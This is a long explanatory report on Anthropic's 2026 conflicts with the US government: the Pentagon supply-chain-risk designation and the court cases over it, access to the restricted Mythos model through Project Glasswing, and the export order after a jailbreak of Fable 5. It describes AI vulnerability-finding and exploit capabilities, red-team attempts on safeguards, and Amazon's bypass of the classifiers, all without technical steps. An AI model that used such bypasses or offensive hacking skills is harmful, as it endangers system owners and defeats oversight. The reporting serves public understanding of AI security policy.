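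Michael's memorandum linked the disagreement over terms to sabotage by claiming that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat if it believed the department had crossed the company's limits. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot access it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings outsiders cannot readily inspect. That left the department's distrust of Anthropic as the only difference between the company and its competitors.

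The department did not act as though it feared sabotage, either. Hegseth threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security, then announced three days later that Anthropic was a danger to national security. On 4 March, the day after the determination was signed, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, other parts of the government were seeking Anthropic's new Mythos model. This fits a bargaining tactic or a punishment much better than a sincere belief that Anthropic was a saboteur.

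### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked both posts and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that it had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by giving the company no notice of its reasons and no chance to answer them.

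Lin also ruled that the designation did not meet the statute's requirements. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. Hegseth had asserted that no milder measures were available but had not discussed any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic, one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome.

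At the hearing, a government lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. Lin did reject Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, dwelt on how unpredictable AI is, as Bloomberg Government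 reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", a fair description that applies equally to the models the department would buy instead.

On 25 September the court ruled for the department, two to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the statute covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He left the weighing of a new technology's risks to the secretary, and found that Hegseth had broken neither the Act nor the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

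The two designations rest on different statutes, so one can be lawful and the other unlawful. The courts' views of the Constitution are much harder to reconcile, since Lin found two violations and the D.C. Circuit majority found none. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for using a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, raised a more practical concern for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can make a company a supply-chain risk.

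On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would grant the request. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive.

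The section 4713 designation has stayed in force. In early September, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk for both the department and its contractors, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The department said that month that it had stopped using the company's products.

### What a customer's power can achieve

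The department could get AI from other companies. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. In a message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He apologised for the message after it leaked. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

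OpenAI's deal shows why a single developer's refusal is weak. The developer loses the business, but the department can replace it, perhaps with some delay and a somewhat worse model. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, do without the best models or try to compel a company under the Defense Production Act.

Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and would cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the measures. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to the Pentagon. Several law firms had suggested that defence contractors reconsider their dealings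 with Anthropic. Much of the early damage therefore came from companies that were unsure what the law required and did not want to anger the government.

These are Anthropic's own estimates, and they assume that every measure takes effect. The government replied that the company's revenue had kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked most of the measures by then. But the section 4713 designation was in force during those months, so the growth suggests that Anthropic can survive being excluded only from Pentagon work.

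Despite the exclusion, Anthropic could still train and release models, and sell them for anything other than defence work. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, it announced that it would give Mythos to selected organisations for defensive security work. It had briefed senior officials on the model beforehand but did not need the Pentagon's permission. The government needed a different power to take a model away from the public, and it used that power in the June order, which some critics suspected was further retaliation.

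## Claude Mythos Preview: who may use a restricted model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. No government had asked the company to hold it back, so the argument was about who else should have it. The Trump administration wanted the model for federal agencies but objected when Anthropic tried to give it to about 70 more organisations.

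### What Anthropic said the model could do

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributed its hacking ability to general skill at programming and reasoning. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch statement of 7 April, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities in a few weeks, meaning flaws that the software's developers did not know about. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance, and they included some in every major operating system and web browser.

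One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. Developers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them.

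To break into a system, an attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, the code or input that takes advantage of it. Anthropic claimed a large improvement in both skills. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, but a working exploit also helps them by proving that a flaw is real.

### How Project Glasswing chose its members

Anthropic gave eleven launch partners access to the model: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorgan Chase; and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A repair to Windows or Linux protects everyone who uses it, so a few dozen well-chosen organisations could protect many people.

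Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Members used the model through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, so they never held the weights. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called this "differential access" in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

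Anthropic wanted to release models of this class to everyone once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It also suggested that an independent body might be better suited to run large security projects of this kind. In the meantime, Anthropic, a private company, was deciding which banks and software makers could check their systems with the best tool available.

### What outside testers found

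UK AISI tested the model soon after the launch and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step takeover of a company network, a test the institute later used on Kimi K3. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

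Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Once the free credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. At those prices an attempt would have cost at most $12,500, and probably much less, because a model on a long task usually reads far more than it writes.

UK AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company, because the network had no defenders. The model got stuck on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involved industrial equipment.

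Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that in May the institute tested a newer version, which took over the company network in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Glasswing members already had the stronger version from 7 April, while some early tests, apparently including UK AISI's, used an unfinished internal version. The first published results therefore understated the capabilities of the model people were arguing over.

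The research group Epoch AI looked at the two hacking skills separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic's credits had also paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

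The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher, calling the programme "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch's evidence does not rule out that view, but Mythos still stood out because its clearest lead was in exploiting flaws, which is the more worrying skill in an attacker's hands.

### Federal agencies want the model

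Anthropic briefed staff at CISA and CAISI before the launch, according to *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, a Bloomberg report reprinted in the Miami Herald. One senior official later described the episode as a "red flashing light". Urgent calls continued around the clock for days, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026).

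Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-assisted attacks could destabilise the banking system. On the day of the launch, he and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street leaders to a meeting in Washington and urged them to use Mythos on their own systems. By 17 April JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were testing it, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*. Officials in Britain and Canada also met senior bankers about the threat.

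The Treasury and the Energy Department, which help protect the financial system and the electric grid, wanted Mythos because it could show them where companies and local governments were vulnerable. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quotes an official as saying that "every agency except War wants to" use Anthropic. The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation did not stop other agencies, because at that point it barred Anthropic only from Pentagon contracts.

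On 14 April, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, sent Cabinet departments an email headed "Mythos Model Access". Barbaccia works in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. He wrote that OMB was working with the intelligence community and AI companies on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". He promised more information within weeks but did not commit to access or a date. The recipients included officials at the Pentagon, which was arguing in court at the time that Anthropic was a security risk.

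OMB soon played down the email. A spokesperson said OMB had no policy process under way and was "not giving access to anything to agencies", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026).

The same day, 17 April, Dario Amodei met Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, at the White House. Both sides called the meeting productive, and neither announced an agreement. A White House official had said beforehand that any new technology would need a testing period.

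One administration official dismissed Anthropic's warnings as "fear tactics" and told Axios that the company was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". Anthropic did have a motive, since it was fighting the Pentagon in court and an alarming model gave other departments a reason to talk to it. But tests by UK AISI, which had no such motive, supported much of what the company had said.

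Federal agencies had uneven access to Mythos. The NSA is part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic, but by late April it was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft software, according to a Bloomberg report cited in eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. CISA, which helps protect power plants and banks, had no access on 21 April, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

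CISA was still waiting for access to Mythos in June, when a White House official called it "imminent" (Nextgov/FCW, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*). *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 10 June that agencies still had no clear guidance on using the model. The government therefore caused much of the delay itself.

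### The objection to 70 more organisations

In late April Anthropic planned to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had the model. An administration official said on 29 April that the White House opposed the plan, according to Lowenkron and Anderson in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. Press reports attributed the opposition to the risk of misuse and a shortage of computing capacity, citing unnamed officials or sources for both reasons.

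The worry about misuse was reasonable. Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026) recalled that outsiders had got hold of the model on launch day, and that in late March Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. An objection on these grounds protects anyone whose systems a criminal might attack. Stricter vetting and monitoring of new members would largely address it.

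Officials also feared that more users would leave the government with worse service, because every request to a hosted model takes up computer chips. David Sacks, then an AI adviser to the president, was among those who believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic had signed deals for more capacity, but it would take time to arrive. The company replied that "Compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic knew its own capacity better than Sacks did, but it also had a commercial reason to deny a shortage.

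This second reason is about protecting the government as a customer. It would apply even if all 70 newcomers were trustworthy, and it would no longer apply if Anthropic reserved some capacity for federal use. The best defence is that government use can protect the public too. For example, if the NSA finds a flaw in Windows and tells Microsoft, everyone who runs Windows benefits.

But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and unrepaired flaws help it do that. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say whether anyone in the administration had used Mythos offensively, and there is no evidence that the objection was meant to keep flaws open. Still, the White House was competing with the 70 organisations for the model while telling Anthropic whether they should have it, so it was poorly placed to judge their claims.

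The objection had no legal force. Officials made it in private conversations, and the reports mention no order or statute. The Decoder wrote that the White House had "rejected" the plan, which wrongly implies that the White House had the authority to approve it.

Anthropic nevertheless had good reason to listen to the White House, which might soon help it. That same week, the White House was drafting an executive action that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation and adopt Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

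### More defenders and more leaks

The launch-day leak is well supported, since Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) drew on documents and a person familiar with the matter. It reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got access on 7 April and kept using the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). If they got in that way, the weak point was one of Anthropic's own suppliers, and limiting access to fewer members would not have prevented the leak.

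More members mean more staff, contractors and passwords. If, for illustration, each member independently had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup> for n members, or about 39% for 50 members, 70% for 120 and 87% for 200. Nobody knows the real rate, but at least one leak becomes likely long before membership reaches the "hundreds of thousands of organizations" that Anthropic thinks will need such tools.

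The harm from a leak depends on what leaks. If an outsider uses a member's login, Anthropic can cut off the account once it notices, though the intruder may already have built an attack. Stolen weights would be far worse, but adding members barely affects that risk when none of them holds the weights. Members also build up lists of flaws they have not yet repaired, and a thief who stole such a list could exploit the flaws without access to the model.

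Wider access therefore helps most when the new member can fix the flaws it finds. While testing Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives this figure and puts the members' total at more than ten thousand serious flaws.

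Open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers, did less well. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed only 75. Some asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic pointed out that most maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before a flaw becomes public, and that its count had probably missed some repairs. It also admitted that its reports were adding to an overloaded system. Giving Mythos to more people who search for flaws would not help open-source software much without more people to fix them.

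Organisations on the waiting list could still fix flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy and which Anthropic's customers had used to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Since Mythos stood out most for building exploits, one could argue that restricting it hindered attackers much more than defenders. The counter-argument is that Mythos saves skilled labour, which defenders lack. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, said that Mythos scans code much faster and helps experienced staff reduce false alarms.

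Rapid progress in AI hacking favoured wider access. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Early access would give defenders a head start only until then. The case for admitting the 70 was therefore fairly strong, provided that they had their own code to repair and could keep their accounts secure.

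### What Anthropic did, and who got in abroad

About five weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding some 150 organisations, about twice the number the White House had opposed adding, which brought the total to around 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company first worked closely with the US government for several weeks, but not whether the government approved the list or dropped its objection. If the White House accepted the expansion in exchange for the delay, the delay used up between a tenth and a fifth of the lead that Anthropic expected defenders to have.

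Anthropic also explained its choices more fully this time. Every new member had to meet its security requirements before getting the model. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included many suppliers whose code other organisations and governments rely on. They also included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, which the first group had largely lacked. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) noted that Anthropic declined to name the new members. Outsiders therefore could not check how well they fitted the criteria.

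Foreign governments had been asking for access since April. They wanted to know what they would face once attackers had similar tools, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). At the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, financiers from around the world worried that such models could get past banks' defences. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had decided to give access to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which would be the first EU agency to have the model.

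The new members came from more than 15 countries. The Financial Times listed Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among them, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations*. NATO and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix also got access. Most of those named are American allies or based in allied countries, which fits Anthropic's view that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI.

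In October 2026 Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the "Specialized Access" tier of a larger programme that security teams can apply to. The programme also covers newer models, including a successor to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

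## The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 9 June 2026, a week after expanding Project Glasswing, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the general public. Three days later the US government ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to it, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July with an extra filter, after making several promises to the government.

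### The launch and the tests before it

Anthropic launched one model under two names. It gave Glasswing members Claude Mythos 5, with the hacking safeguards lifted, and released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 had classifiers that blocked requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on its answers. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next-best model, answered the blocked requests. This happened in less than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

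Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, meant to ensure that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would still reach only harmless material.

Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic disclosed on launch day that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief testing period. One outside partner sent Fable 5 openly harmful hacking requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of the requests.

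It is unclear whether the government approved the launch. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told officials the date several times and that they did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, in a report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Other sources said that officials had warned the company to expect the launch to be the first test of the 2 June executive order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

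Some officials already distrusted Anthropic over Glasswing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off its access when the government asked. Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

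### How Amazon's report reached the White House

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. Its researchers tested Fable 5 after the launch, found a way past some of the safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos, and Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other developers.

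Amazon gave officials its report that night. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, and Fox Business added that these companies had found a workaround too. Neither outlet named the companies or gave any technical detail, so the public evidence is almost entirely what people have said about Amazon's report.

### Friday 12 June

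The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. An official also claimed that the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and unreachable. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

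They also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, who still advised the president, wrote that Amodei had called the jailbreak a minor risk and declined to fix it. The company's side says it never refused to fix anything. Both versions may be partly true. Anthropic says it spent the afternoon arguing that the bypass was simple, that other models could do the same things and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Both models were still online after the deadline. Officials who thought they had an emergency probably saw that as a refusal.

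Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. He told the company it now needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". According to Dawn, he cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. But *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, noted that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. He apparently named a danger without offering evidence. He relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but lawyers doubt that it covers a model people use over the internet.

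### Why everyone lost access

Americans could still legally use both models under Lutnick's order. But under the deemed-export rule, letting a French engineer in California use Fable 5 counts as exporting it to France. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, since a payment card or an internet address does not reveal it. The order took effect at once, so the company had no time to build a system for checking passports. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

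Mythos 5 was also hard to keep running, even though only selected organisations had it, because those organisations employ foreigners. So does Anthropic, where many foreign staff needed the models for their work. The government's own red teams at the NSA, which attack systems to find weak points before an enemy does, lost Mythos because they had been using it through Glasswing, according to an official cited by The Economist and relayed by Defense One (2026). If the Washington Post's account is right, the NSA had lobbied for the kind of controls that ended its access.

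### What the bypass produced

Officials feared that anyone could now use the hacking abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous for the public. Amazon's researchers had obtained much less than that. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June, Anthropic described the flaws as few, minor and already known.

Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration: those three, GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, which is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

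Much of this comes from one side or the other:

| Claim | Who makes it | Support from others |
|---|---|---|
| The workaround opened the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5 | Fox Business, drawing on officials | No published evidence |
| Amazon's researchers obtained only routine defensive work | Anthropic | An outside expert who read the report |
| Other models could produce similar results | Anthropic | Several outside experts |
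| The eight named models wrote the same demonstration | Anthropic | None |
| CAISI considers the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic | None |

The outside expert was Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and helped set up the Defense Department's programme for rewarding people who report flaws. She told Axios that the government's reaction was "way out of line" with the contents of the report. She thought Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Anthropic had brought her in and given her the report, so she was not wholly independent. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration responded by calling her a "radical Democrat". That response does not rebut her reading of the report.

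Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, and he also said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Amrith Ramkumar, who covered the story for the Wall Street Journal, told Sy and Hudgins of PBS that many experts who had seen the report considered the government's response an overreaction. The claim that other models could do these things is therefore well supported, though the exact list of models comes only from Anthropic.

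The company's argument has a gap, however, because a test made up of easy flaws cannot distinguish a strong model from a weak one. The replication shows that Amazon's results were harmless, but not what Fable 5 would have done if someone had used the same method on a much harder target. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they had not passed the level set by Mythos. That position is coherent, because a jailbreak of a stronger model may be worse even if its first results are trivial. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. To prove this convincingly, the company would need to try the method on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do, and it does not describe such a test in its account.

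The government's account of its own evidence is less detailed. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said they did not need to.

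Kessler's answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI tested both the original and the improved safeguards and thought highly of them. Together they suggest that the government withdrew a model on the advice of testers who had a high opinion of its safeguards. But CAISI may have formed that opinion only after the order, or Kessler may have been describing its work in general. He did not tell the committee what CAISI had found before 12 June.

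### Security or retaliation

Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) raised the possibility of "political retribution" on the first night. Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, told CyberScoop that he was a little sceptical because of the administration's "announced antipathy to this company" (*Lawmakers leery about Trump administration’s Anthropic order*). Secretary of War Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion two days after the order, when he boasted of having thrown Anthropic out of his department and said, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move" (Fortune, 2026).

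Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. He wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and thought the problem "should be easily resolved". A senior White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate (quoted in Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

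Another explanation is that officials suspected a China-linked group of having gained access to Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes this to a single unnamed person familiar with the matter, who did not say which group it was or how it gained access. Anthropic said the White House never raised the subject in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. If officials did have this suspicion, it would explain why they chose export controls, which suit a concern about foreign access better than one about weak safeguards.

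The evidence fits a real security scare better than a plan to hurt Anthropic. The warning came from one of the company's own investors. Bessent, who took Jassy's call, had urged banks to use Mythos only two months earlier. The government lifted the controls within 18 days, and in that time it also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. But the old quarrel probably mattered. Officials complained of a lack of trust, and if they had liked the company, they might have given it more than 90 minutes to explain why a jailbreak was harmless.

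### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic complained that the government had recalled a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But Fable 5 had been public for only four days, and customers still had Opus 4.8, so most of them lost an improvement they had barely begun to use.

Security teams had more to lose, especially those in Glasswing. Camille Stewart Gloster, a deputy national cyber director under President Biden, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the order shortened the limited time defenders had to prepare before attackers fully adopted such tools. She also warned that a ban on foreigners splits security teams, because they recruit worldwide.

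Stamos organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on Sunday 14 June. It had about 80 signatures at first and nearly 150 by Tuesday, some from staff at Google, Nvidia and Adobe. The signatories complained that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. They also argued that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, since other models did similar work every day. These two points weaken each other somewhat, because the more easily other models can replace Fable 5, the less harm came from releasing or withdrawing it.

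Foreign users lost access because of a decision their governments had no say in. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British companies were testing. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". According to Bracy, the order strengthened European demands for home-grown AI. The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh advised companies to plan for AI models suddenly becoming unavailable. Foreign customers' loss of confidence may well outlast the shutdown, since they now know they can lose access in an evening.

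Chinese developers stood to gain from the order. In an August letter, five Democratic senators pointed out that the share price of a Chinese lab on the US export blacklist had roughly doubled after the order (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They did not show that the order caused the rise.

The order came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Its investors now had to consider that the government could take its best product offline without warning.

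The order may also have damaged the voluntary testing that CAISI depends on. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would cooperate with the government's testers if it thought their results were wrong and could lead to such drastic action. Kessler, by contrast, told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process. Both effects are plausible, since companies may stay in the programme out of fear but be less frank with the people who run it.

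### Congress asks for reasons

Republicans in Congress were more cautious than Democrats. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that the administration was right to treat AI hacking as a national-security matter, but that the response should not put American companies, allies and defenders at a disadvantage. Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat, said that political appointees were making decisions that experts should make. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, withheld judgment until he had heard the government's reasons.

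On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published. They asked for the tests behind the decision. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and what the company would have to do to get the controls lifted. They wanted answers by 26 June. Anthropic had to negotiate to find out the same things.

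### How the controls came off

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, and they met Cairncross and other officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. The talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can build.

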